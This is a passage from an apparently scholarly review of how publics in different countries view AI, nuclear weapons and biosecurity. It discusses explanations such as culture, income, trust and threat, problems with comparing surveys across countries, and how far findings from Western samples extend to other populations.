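Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found that people in individualist countries accepted AI less than people in collectivist ones. But within the US, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists tended to support the use of AI more. The studies define individualism differently, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, it would be wrong to infer from the pattern between countries that individualistic Americans dislike AI.

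It would also be a mistake to rule out culture because people's own values don't predict their opinions within a country. Culture can influence a whole society through its schools, laws and newspapers. If a collectivist tradition leads journalists to present AI as a national project, individualists in that country will read the same articles as everyone else. People's own collectivism might then have no effect on their opinions, even if the tradition causes the gap with other countries. To test this, researchers need to measure both respondents' own values and the values common in their society, across many countries.

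### Income, information and trust in government

In a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kiss and Rosa-García compared several explanations using country averages from the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues. People in emerging economies accept and trust AI more than people in advanced economies. In one version of the analysis, Kiss and Rosa-García grouped Hungary, Poland and Romania with the advanced economies, which makes the comparison closer to one between Western and non-Western countries.

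The table shows how the gap changes after adjusting for other differences. The gap is in standard deviations, a measure of how far the 47 countries typically are from their average. The last column also adjusts for income per head, age, sex, education and AI literacy, which includes how much people say they know about AI, how confident they are in using it and whether they have had training.

| How much higher emerging economies score | No adjustment | Adjusted for democracy | Adjusted for everything |
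|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | 1.65 | 1.17 | -0.22 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy | 1.79 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Trust in AI | 1.55 | 1.00 | -0.02 |

Democracy accounts for roughly a third of each gap. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to governments that don't explain their decisions may be more willing to accept machines that don't either. They did not test this on individuals. Their main measure of democracy also includes political culture, so democracy's effect may be partly cultural.

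The full set of adjustments removed the gaps in acceptance and trust, and left about a third of the gap in whether people consider AI trustworthy. Most of the association with individualism also disappeared. Among equally democratic countries, acceptance of AI was 0.42 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of individualism. This difference fell to 0.25 after adjusting for income and demographics, and to almost nothing after adjusting for AI literacy. For belief that AI is trustworthy, the difference fell from 0.54 to 0.21.

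Results adjusted for AI literacy are hard to interpret. Training may make people more accepting of AI, but people who already like AI are also more likely to seek training. If values affect who seeks it, adjusting for literacy also removes some of the effect of culture. Pew Research Center found that national income is much more closely related to fears about jobs and inequality than to general concern about AI.

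There is some evidence that people who trust their government more also have more positive views of AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* cites three studies that found this. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in "flawed" democracies trusted government bodies more and were more positive about AI than people in "full" democracies, although they did not trust AI products more. The pattern also exists within Europe, so it is not simply a difference between the West and other countries.

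Trust and information are hard to separate where the state controls the media. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* describes research in China that linked people's media use to their view of AI's benefits but not its risks. State-controlled media may present AI favourably, and people who trust the state may be more likely to believe that coverage.

All these results concern attitudes to AI itself, not safety policy. Someone may accept AI precisely because they trust the government to regulate it.

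### Living near a nuclear-armed enemy

Threat explains views on nuclear weapons better than it explains views on AI. Most people in South Korea, Taiwan and India, which all face nuclear-armed rivals, approve of building nuclear weapons, or building more. Poland, which borders Russia, has the highest approval of any Western country in the 24-country survey.

Wealth, threat and alliances cannot easily explain why most South Koreans would approve of building nuclear weapons and fewer than a third of Japanese would. Both countries are rich democracies under American protection, within range of North Korean and Chinese missiles. The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is a more plausible cause. This memory is part of Japanese culture in the everyday sense, but scales of individualism or uncertainty avoidance do not measure it.

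Most people in Indonesia and Nigeria also approve, although neither country has a nuclear-armed neighbour. So a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for majority support. National pride may matter more in these countries, but the survey cannot show this.

Threats may also shape culture. The psychologist Michele Gelfand argues that societies with a history of war, disease or scarcity develop tighter norms because people need to coordinate to survive. If she is right, adjusting for how tight norms are will hide part of the effect of threat, and treating threat and culture as competing explanations will make both look weaker than they are.

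Experiments can test the effects of information and threat. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about a neighbouring country's missile test, then ask everyone about nuclear weapons. They could do the same with news about an AI accident. They can't randomly assign people's upbringing or their country's wealth, so evidence about culture and wealth will usually be weaker.

### Too few countries, too much alike

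Countries also influence one another, which makes comparisons less informative than they look. In 1889, the British statistician Francis Galton objected that societies with similar customs might have copied them from one another or inherited them from the same ancestors, in which case they would not be separate pieces of evidence. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion and a history, and people in the US, Canada, the UK, Ireland and New Zealand read many of the same news stories about AI. If those stories cause worry in all five countries, the result is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

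If a survey covers five countries in each of six regions, and countries in the same region are correlated at 0.5, the 30 countries together provide roughly as much information as ten independent ones (30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation between individualism and worry would have to reach about 0.63 with ten independent countries, compared with 0.36 with 30.

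Thirty countries are also too few to separate many causes, especially when those causes occur together. If income and individualism correlate at 0.8 across countries, the uncertainty about the effect of each is about 1.7 times as large as if they were unrelated (1 ÷ √(1 − 0.8²)). The result then depends largely on the few countries that are rich but collectivist, or poor but individualist, so adding or removing one of them, such as Singapore, could change the conclusion.

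Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest test of culture has 12 explanatory variables for 42 countries. That is 3.5 countries per variable, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. The model explains 93% of the variation in acceptance, but with so few cases it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. The researchers acknowledge that even 47 countries limit how much they can adjust for. Interviewing more people in the same countries would not help, because it would not add countries.

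Studies of migrants could help separate culture from the other explanations. People who move to Canada from India and Sweden live under the same government and see much of the same news. If the two groups' views on AI still differed after researchers adjusted for income and education, upbringing would be a more likely cause. But migrants are not typical of the countries they leave, so the findings might not apply to people who stay.

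### How much each explanation can claim

Western and non-Western publics support the treaty banning nuclear weapons about equally, and majorities almost everywhere want AI regulated, so there is little difference to explain on these questions. There is more to explain in worry about AI, willingness to own nuclear weapons and fear of disease. No study has tested all the explanations together, so the table gives judgements rather than measurements of how much each one explains.

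| Explanation | AI | Nuclear weapons | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | A modest part of the differences among Americans over regulation; between nothing and a moderate part of the gap between countries in acceptance | Some of the differences among Americans over nuclear use; an unknown part of the gap in willingness to own the weapons | Possibly some of the gap in mask-wearing; unknown for laboratory rules |
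| Income | Much of the gap in fears about jobs, but little of the gap in general concern | Little, since both rich and poor countries have majorities for building them | Possibly much of the gap in worry about disease |
| Information | Possibly some of the gap in acceptance, though people who like AI may also learn more about it | Unknown | Unknown between countries |
| Political system and trust in government | Up to about a third of the gap in acceptance | Unknown, though trust could raise approval of a government's decision to build | Unknown |
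| Threat | Some of the support for military AI | Much in South Korea, Taiwan and India; little in Japan, Indonesia or Nigeria | Possibly much of the gap in worry, because infectious diseases kill more people in poorer countries |

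## Whether the same question measures the same thing in different countries

The same question can measure somewhat different things in different countries, because pollsters reach different kinds of people and because people understand words and answer scales differently. These problems make gaps of a few points between countries unreliable. They are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, since they push answers in different directions and sometimes hide a gap.

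### Who is in the sample

Online panels in middle-income countries mostly reach people who live in cities, have more education and use the internet a lot. Ipsos acknowledges this about its own polls and describes its samples in these countries as the more "connected" part of the population. Pew Research Center does not use volunteer online panels for international polling because it doubts that they are representative and because there is no established measure of their accuracy across countries, according to its *Survey Mode and Sample Design*.

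An online panel with too many heavy internet users could hide a real difference between countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 34% of Polish adults had heard a lot about AI. The share was 68% among those who were online almost constantly and 26% among everyone else, so roughly a fifth of Polish adults were online almost constantly. If that group made up half of an online panel, the panel would put Polish awareness at 47%, the same as Pew's US figure, and the real gap of 13 points would disappear.

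The direction of the error depends on the question. A panel with too many graduates overstates the gap between India and the West on general concern about AI, but understates it on job losses.

### By phone, in person or online

Pew selects people at random almost everywhere but interviews them in different ways. Its 2025 survey on AI used three methods, and the choice of method correlated closely with whether a country was Western.

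| Method | Western countries | Non-Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, UK | Japan, South Korea |
| Face to face | None | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
| Standing panel, mostly online | Australia, US | None |

Pew interviews people in person where phone coverage is patchy. Its interviewers go to randomly chosen city blocks and villages, visit about every fifth home, and pick one adult in each at random. But if people answer differently in person, part of any gap between Western and non-Western countries could come from the interview method.

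Lupu and Wolsky (2023), in *Survey Mode Effects in a Developing Country*, write that phone surveys tend to produce more extreme answers than face-to-face surveys, and more answers meant to make a good impression. IPA's *Mode Effects in Remote Surveys* (2021), a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, also found limited evidence that people try harder to make a good impression by phone.

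In Pew's 2025 survey, the share of people who called infectious disease a "major threat" was 32 points lower in rich countries than in middle-income countries. If phone interviews encourage extreme answers, they should have raised the share in rich countries, so the true gap may be wider.

People may admit more in an online survey than to an interviewer they want to impress. The Living Library's *Personal finance questions elicit slightly different answers in phone surveys than online* reports a Pew experiment in which 20% of Americans online said their finances were in poor shape, compared with 14% by phone. Americans and Australians, who mostly answered online, were among the three publics most concerned about AI in 2025, at 50% and 49%. Canadians, who answered by phone, were at 45%. The survey method could account for a gap that small, though people may find it less embarrassing to admit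 worrying about AI than being short of money. The survey method could not account for the gap between the US and South Korea, where 16% were mainly concerned.

The contrast between Pew's results and Gallup's own is more likely to come from the questions than from who collected the answers. Gallup was itself one of three organisations that directed the fieldwork for Pew's 2026 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026).

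### People with no opinion

In many countries, about a fifth or more of adults told Pew Research Center they were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and in some middle-income countries about four in ten or more did. A low share expecting job losses may therefore mean that people are confident or that they have not formed a view.

In Pew Research Center's 2026 results, counting only people with an opinion narrows the gap between high-income and middle-income countries from 19 points to about 16.

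The result is rough because the country with the median share of pessimists may not be the one with the median share of unsure people. Three invented countries have the same medians as Pew's middle-income group.

| | Expect fewer jobs | Unsure | Expect fewer jobs, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Country B | 36% | 10% | 40% |
| Country C | 50% | 34% | 76% |
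| Median | 36% | 34% | 50% |

Dividing the medians gives 55% (36 ÷ 66), but the true median among people with an opinion is 50%. A five-point error in either group could change Pew's 16-point gap to 11 or 21 points.

The calculation is more exact for a single country. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs because of AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among those with an opinion, it rose from 77% to 83%, so people changing their minds account for slightly less of the rise than the original figures suggest.

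Leaving out unsure respondents also assumes that they would have split the same way as everyone else. In middle-income countries they tend to be poorer, less educated and less aware of AI, so they might well have split differently.

When a survey has no "don't know" option, some people without an opinion choose a middle answer and can't be told apart from people who hold that view. Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* describes experiments on online panels in the US and Australia. When Americans could not say they had never heard of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, 34% expressed some confidence in him and 42% not too much. When they could, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares at the extremes hardly changed. In Australia, the share calling Chinese universities "average" fell from 47% to 33% when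 people could answer "not sure".

Pew's middle answer on AI, "equally concerned and excited", might attract undecided people in the same way. That would affect South Korea most, since 61% of people there chose it. However, adding the extra option in the experiments mostly didn't change the order of countries, because the differences between countries were much larger than the option's effect.

Nonresponse also varies by age. In five non-Western countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey), adults aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to answer when Pew asked in 2025 how much they had heard about AI. In South Korea, 6% of the older group and 52% of the younger group said they had heard a lot, but some of that difference may reflect older people who gave no answer.

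### Testing whether scores are comparable

A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group compared. Researchers can test for this when they have asked several questions about one attitude. Their statistical model treats each answer as the sum of a starting point, the strength of the person's attitude multiplied by a weight, and random error. They then check three things in order.

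| Step | What must be the same in every country | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The questions do not measure one shared attitude, so no comparison of scores is sound |
| Metric | The weight of each question | The same change in attitude moves answers by different amounts, so researchers cannot safely compare how the attitude relates to income or age |
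| Scalar | The starting point of each question | People with the same attitude give different answers, so averages are not comparable |

Suppose two people from different countries both support regulating AI with a strength of 4, and the weight is 0.5 in both countries. If the starting point is 2 in the first country and 3 in the second, the first person will answer 4 (2 + 0.5 × 4) and the second will answer 5 (3 + 0.5 × 4). The second country's public will therefore appear to support regulation more, even if support is equally strong in both countries.

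If questions fail the metric step, some of them may have different meanings in different groups, as *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) notes in a study of problematic AI use. The scalar step matters most for ranking countries. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), a study of people who do small online jobs, explains that comparing average answers requires passing this step fully, while comparing the underlying attitudes that the model estimates requires passing it at least in part. Its own questions passed in part, after the researchers allowed five starting points to vary between countries.

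Scales can pass all three steps, though the example here covers only two countries, both rich. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) tested questions on media literacy in the US and Singapore, and the model fit almost as well when the starting points were required to be equal.

The scalar step often fails when more countries are compared. In the survey of military AI by Jungherr and colleagues, the questions about the six uses passed the metric step but not the scalar one. The finding that people who see benefits in AI are more supportive of its military use is therefore more reliable than the finding that Chinese and Taiwanese respondents are more supportive than Europeans.

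Yang and Ma found the same pattern of passes and failures in the 68-country data on trust in scientists. The original study linked lower trust to populist attitudes to science, but this link did not hold in Yang and Ma's corrected scores. As with the changes in rank, this was mainly because the corrected scores left out two of the four aspects of trust. Yang and Ma also note that researchers developed the questions with online samples in the US, so they may not cover what makes a scientist trustworthy elsewhere.

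Psychologists still disagree about how much weight to give these tests. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Napier and Jost argue that requiring invariance is rarely appropriate when comparing cultures. Sterner and Goretzko wrote a reply, and Yang and Ma cite both.

A more practical limit is that the tests need several questions about the same attitude. Researchers can't apply them to Pew's question on concern about AI or to the question on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, because each is the only question on its attitude.

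For single questions, researchers can ask respondents to rate invented people as well as themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) used this method with people in China and Mexico, who were asked how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The Chinese respondents also rated the invented people higher, and adjusting for this reversed the order of the two countries. A survey on AI could describe someone who checks the news every day for signs of dangerous AI, and ask how worried that person is.

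### Agreement and extreme answers

Studies find that populations differ in how they use answer scales. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the US. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the Canadian and US students, and the US students chose the ends of the scale most often. But the differences were generally small and did not change how the countries compared on average.

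Anne-Wil Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006), which covered 26 countries, found that people in more collectivist countries tended to agree more with survey statements, regardless of content. It also found that people who answered in English chose more middle answers than people who answered in their native language. A poll in English could therefore make Nigerians or Indians seem more moderate than they are.

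Non-Western publics also differ from one another. In the 24-country survey on nuclear weapons, Turks and Indonesians were almost equally likely to approve of building them, but Turks were about twice as likely to approve strongly. Turks were also about twice as likely to strongly reject the idea that nuclear use can be moral. They may feel more strongly on both questions, or they may be more willing to choose the strongest answer. Combining the two "approve" answers avoids this problem but does not remove the effect of automatic agreement, which could explain only part of the gap between Western and non-Western publics in that survey.

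### Words that do not translate

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A question about *anquan* in AI could make one person think of a system that escapes human control and another of hackers or stolen personal data. The term for biosecurity, *shengwu anquan*, also means biosafety, so it covers both preventing laboratory accidents and stopping terrorists. If 80% of Chinese respondents supported more *anquan* in AI and 70% of Americans supported more "AI safety", the two groups might be supporting different policies.

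The same problem can arise in Western languages. The German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* also mean both "safety" and "security", so a comparison of the US with Germany could go wrong in the same way.

Pollsters often check a translation by asking a second translator to put it back into the original language. This may not catch the ambiguity of the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". A translator who sees it next to "AI" may write "AI safety", which matches the original question but does not show what ordinary respondents will understand. Pollsters can reduce this risk by naming the danger, for example by asking about an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

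Lau and Nugroho report that a general definition of AI, as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, confused more people than it helped in the four countries where Gallup tested its survey. Gallup's final definition instead lists common uses, such as writing text and making images, and names tools familiar in each country. More people should understand it, but respondents in different countries are no longer given exactly the same examples. Gallup planned to check during the 2026 survey whether the definition produced comparable answers.

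### Fear of speaking freely

Fear of the authorities may have affected answers about AI in China and about nuclear weapons in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. List experiments, which keep each person's view of any one statement secret, can measure this effect. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used them in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

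Fear does not affect survey answers equally under every authoritarian government. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and found that support for Vladimir Putin was within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Russians may have become more cautious since then, as the experiments took place seven years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

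Both studies asked about rulers, who are riskier to discuss than AI or pathogens, so people probably hide their views less in surveys about AI or pathogens. But a gap of 20 or 30 points between direct and indirect answers in China is a reason not to rely on small differences between Chinese and Western publics.

List experiments also need large samples. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement in the counts, the margin of error is about 12 points (1.96 × √(1 ÷ 500 + 1 ÷ 500)), compared with three points for a direct question to all 1,000. A list experiment of that size could detect fear as strong as that found in China but could miss milder fear.

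People can also protect themselves by not answering. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) notes that in a few countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to respond to the question. Pew does not name the countries or say whether those who didn't respond were afraid or unsure. If most of them distrusted their government, the published figures understate distrust in those countries.

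Missing answers cannot explain the highest result in that survey, the 89% of Indians who said they trusted their country to regulate AI. Pew's percentages include people who gave no answer, so the figure would still be 89% even if all of those people distrusted their country on this. The true share could be lower only if some respondents hid their distrust or if people who refused to be interviewed were more distrustful than those who agreed.

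## How far findings from Western samples can be extended

Experimental results that replicate at all have usually pointed the same way in the other countries where researchers have tested them. But most of those tests used students and online volunteers, who may resemble Western participants more than they resemble other people in their own countries. Findings about how many people hold an opinion are riskier to extend. The best-known results on how people judge human extinction come from the UK and the US, and some parts of them may hold elsewhere better than others.

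### The argument for caution

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that behavioural scientists had no good grounds for treating such people as typical of humanity. In leading journals from six branches of psychology, 96% of samples between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialised countries (including Israel), which had about 12% of the world's people. The US alone supplied 68% of samples. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a 2025 review of research on organisations, also found that most samples came from the US.

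Henrich and colleagues collected many cases where results differed between populations, so a narrow sample can mislead. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion barely affected San foragers in southern Africa. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Americans usually offer nearly half, but people in some small-scale societies offer much less.

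WEIRD participants were often at one end of the range, which makes them a poor choice if researchers can study only one population. Nobody could reliably predict which findings would vary across populations. Henrich and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should not make claims about people in general from studies of one unusual group.

This shows only that a Western finding might fail elsewhere. Henrich and colleagues also described findings that were similar across populations. Some of the variation may come from people understanding a task differently. For example, someone who thinks accepting money creates a debt may refuse a generous offer in the ultimatum game, even if they agree with Americans about what is fair.

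How unusual Americans are varies by topic. They are at one end of the range for worry about AI, but Americans and Indians were about equally likely to approve of a hypothetical nuclear strike by their own country on a terrorist laboratory.

### Measuring cultural distance

A country is not simply WEIRD or not. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, proposed measuring how far apart any two cultures are, using an index from genetics. Geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Muthukrishna and colleagues did the same with answers to the World Values Survey, treating each possible answer as a variant. The index is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between the two populations:

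cultural distance = variation between the populations ÷ total variation

It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both populations. It is 1 if everyone within each population gives the same answer and the two populations' answers differ. For a yes-or-no question and two populations of equal size, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares who say yes and *p* their average. The variation between the populations is ((*p₁* − *p*)² + (*p₂* − *p*)²) ÷ 2, and the total variation is *p* × (1 − *p*).

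Here is an invented example with three questions.

| Question | Yes in Country A | Yes in Country B | Variation between | Total variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you trust most people? | 60% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Is religion very important to you? | 90% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Should governments ban nuclear weapons? | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The average cultural distance is about 0.14, and religion accounts for nearly all of it. The two publics agree on the only question about policy. A large cultural distance is therefore a reason to check whether a finding holds in another country, but it does not predict that the finding will fail there.

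Measured distances between countries look small because most variation is among people in the same country. The distance between the US and Germany is 0.069. When the combined opinion of two countries is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the index equals the square of the gap between their shares saying yes, so 0.069 corresponds to 63% in one country and 37% in the other. The countries furthest from the US are at about 0.3, which corresponds to a gap of 55 percentage points.

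Culture also varies within countries, however. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites cultural distances of up to 0.12 within a single country, more than the distance between the US and Germany. A finding from Delhi or Lagos may therefore also need testing elsewhere in India or Nigeria.

### Repeating experiments in other countries

The main evidence against the WEIRD critique comes from *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 published psychology studies with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample did about half of the studies. Fifteen of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard. The researchers then scored each country on how WEIRD it was and divided the countries into a higher and a lower group. Only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between the groups.

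One of the three studies shows why some findings should not be extended to other countries. Americans and people in Hong Kong associate different things with living in the north or south of a city. The team repeated the study in many other countries, although there is no reason to expect wealthier people to live in the same part of every city.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that the project could not have found much cultural variation even if it existed. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and all the samples came from universities or from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The average participant's country was at a cultural distance of 0.062 from the US, which is less than Germany's.

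The two groups were also odd, because Chile was grouped with Germany and Sweden while Uruguay and Costa Rica, also in Latin America, were in the other group. Many participants did not grow up in the country where they took part. Almost 16% were migrants, and in the United Arab Emirates the share was 61%.

To find out what the project could have detected, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated thousands of similar ones. They gave each effect a size in the US and made it shrink with cultural distance:

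effect in a country = effect in the US × (1 − influence × distance ÷ greatest distance)

"Influence" is how much culture matters, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical effect in social psychology is 0.35 standard deviations. If an effect is that size in the US and influence is 1, it shrinks to 0.175 in a country halfway to the greatest cultural distance from the US, and to zero in the most distant country. The table shows how often comparing WEIRD with less WEIRD countries would have detected such a pattern.

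| True pattern | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| The effect is the same everywhere | 1% |
| It is half as large in the most distant countries | 4% |
| It disappears in the most distant countries | 28% |

The project would usually have failed to detect a difference even if an effect had vanished completely in the most distant countries, so its finding of few differences is weak evidence that culture matters little.

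It is not evidence that culture makes a large difference, either. The simulations assumed that effects vary between places only because of culture, but sites also differ in other ways. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are on Schimmelpfennig's team, so they were partly defending their own argument, but the team's new analysis of the real data gave that argument limited support. Using cultural distance instead of two groups slightly increased the estimated influence of culture but did not change the overall conclusion. The team found cultural variation in two of the four studies where theory and earlier evidence had led them to expect it.

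In 2024, Lotem Bassan-Nygate and colleagues published the results of repeating four well-known American international relations experiments in seven democracies, including Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria and the US. The original findings generally held across the seven. This is better evidence for this subject than *Many Labs 2*, because the experiments are closer to nuclear policy and most of the countries are outside the West. But the results may not extend to countries that aren't democracies, such as China, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

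### Levels and effects

Much of the disagreement about how far Western findings can be extended comes from confusing the level of an attitude, which is how many people hold it, with an effect, which is how much the attitude changes when researchers change something, such as the information people read. Suppose researchers in three countries ask whether people would support a treaty limiting advanced AI, and tell a random half of each sample that rival countries have already signed. In each country, the level is the share of people who support the treaty, and the effect is the difference in support between those who were told about the rivals and those who weren't.

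| | Support without the news | Support with the news | Effect of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Country B | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Country C | 70% | 70% | None |

A researcher who predicted the level and the effect in the other two countries from Country A alone would be wrong only about the level in Country B and the effect in Country C.

*Many Labs 2* and the repeated experiments on international relations mostly tested how experimental treatments change people's responses, so they cannot show whether Indians and Americans worry equally about AI. Pew's polls show that they do not, but polls cannot show whether the two publics would react the same way to an AI accident. The four-country experiment on autonomous weapons by Rosendorf and colleagues found similar treatment effects across countries but different average attitudes.

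Whether a message works equally well in two countries can depend on how researchers measure its effect. If it raises support from 40% to 60% in one country and from 85% to 95% in another, the effect in percentage points is twice as large in the first country. But the odds of support (supporters divided by everyone else) increase by a factor of 2.25 in the first country and about 3.4 in the second. Where most people already support a policy, few are left to persuade, so a small change in percentage points may not mean that the message works less well.

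Governments need to know both how much support a policy has and what changes people's minds about it. Negotiators who want to know whether Indonesians would accept a treaty need to measure support in Indonesia, because an American poll cannot show it. For someone planning a campaign to win Indonesians over to the treaty, an American experiment on what changes people's minds is at least a reasonable starting point.

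### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would end humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on the British and American publics and on students at Oxford. They changed the smaller catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead from best to worst. Those who gave that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. They counted participants who chose the second as finding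 extinction uniquely bad.

Participants randomly received different versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
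|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The finding people usually repeat is the one in the first row, that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad. The share who do changes so much with the question's wording that it would be a mistake to treat this as a settled opinion, even in the UK. People seem to think first of the victims, and many give more weight to the lost future once someone mentions it. The low figures in the first row also do not mean that people are indifferent to extinction, since in a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad and respondents on average felt strongly that it should be prevented.

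Levels and effects can differ even between two Western countries. The basic version produced nearly the same result in the UK and the US. Describing sterility instead of death added 23 points in the UK but only 10 in the US, where the increase was not statistically significant. The 13-point gap between these effects is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be partly chance.

The effect of promising a good future is more likely to extend to non-Western publics than any of the levels. It was large in all three samples, and it has a simple explanation: people who expect more from the future have more to lose. But the effect depends on participants accepting the story. Someone who believes that God will decide when the world ends, or that the dead will live again, may not accept that a catastrophe that kills everyone also ends humanity's future.

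Beliefs about the future could also affect how bad people think extinction would be. Among the 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). A correlation among Americans does not show that people in more optimistic countries will judge extinction more harshly.

Countries may also differ in who answers the second question. Schubert and colleagues asked it only of people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, which excluded 17% of the British public sample and 34% of the Oxford students in the basic version. If the same rule excluded many more people in another country, the remaining participants would represent that public less fully.

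A comparison with India or Nigeria would also need larger samples. In the British and American samples, between 144 and 213 people answered the second question in each of the basic and sterility versions. With 1,000 people per version in each country, the margin of error on the difference between two countries' effects would be about six percentage points (1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000)).

### Duties to future generations

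Someone can believe we have duties to future generations without finding extinction uniquely bad. They may think that we must not leave a ruined planet to the people who come after us, but see no harm to anyone if those people never exist. The 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Studies of attitudes to future generations have covered more of the non-Western world, but they test a related belief, not whether people find extinction uniquely bad.

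Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, reported that legal experts and ordinary people, whatever their gender, culture or politics, wanted the law to do much more for people in the distant future. Their later *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) is more cautious about culture, describing the earlier evidence as coming from English-speaking countries and the wider cross-cultural question as open.

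For this later study, Martínez and Winter surveyed 2,938 people in five Western countries (Australia, Canada, Spain, the UK and the US) and five non-Western ones (Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea). Participants widely supported giving future people more legal protection than they have now. They also supported treating at least some future people as legal persons and letting others bring cases on their behalf. In some scenarios, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today.

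This is the most direct evidence that concern for future generations is not only Western. But it leaves out the publics, such as those of Egypt, India and Nigeria, that differ most from Western ones on other questions. The samples average 294 people per country, so national percentages have a margin of error of about six points, before allowing for how researchers recruited participants.

In their earlier surveys, Martínez and Winter compared how much protection people thought the law gives a group with how much it should give, as they explain in an article for Verfassungsblog, a legal website. Suppose one person rates current protection at 20 and the ideal at 50, while another tends to give high numbers and answers 50 and 80. Both want an increase of 30. Subtracting helps when comparing countries because it removes a general tendency to give high ratings, though not a tendency to spread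 answers more widely across the scale. In the surveys, the desired increase was larger for people in the far future than for people in the near future.

People who want more protection for future generations in principle may not support a particular institution for providing it. In *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) asked 1,000 people in each of Sweden, Italy, the US, Brazil, India and Nigeria about ten proposals. A publicly funded council of experts was the most popular in every country except the US, where it came fourth. Lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for policies that mainly benefit them were the two least popular in every country. Letting people sue the government on behalf of future generations was among the top three in four countries, but was less popular in the US and especially in Sweden.

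Fairbrother warns that the samples are not internationally comparable, because the online panels in India and Nigeria had too many young, urban and educated people. How respondents in each country ranked the proposals is therefore more useful than how strongly they supported them. Even the ranking could change if the Nigerian sample included more rural people.

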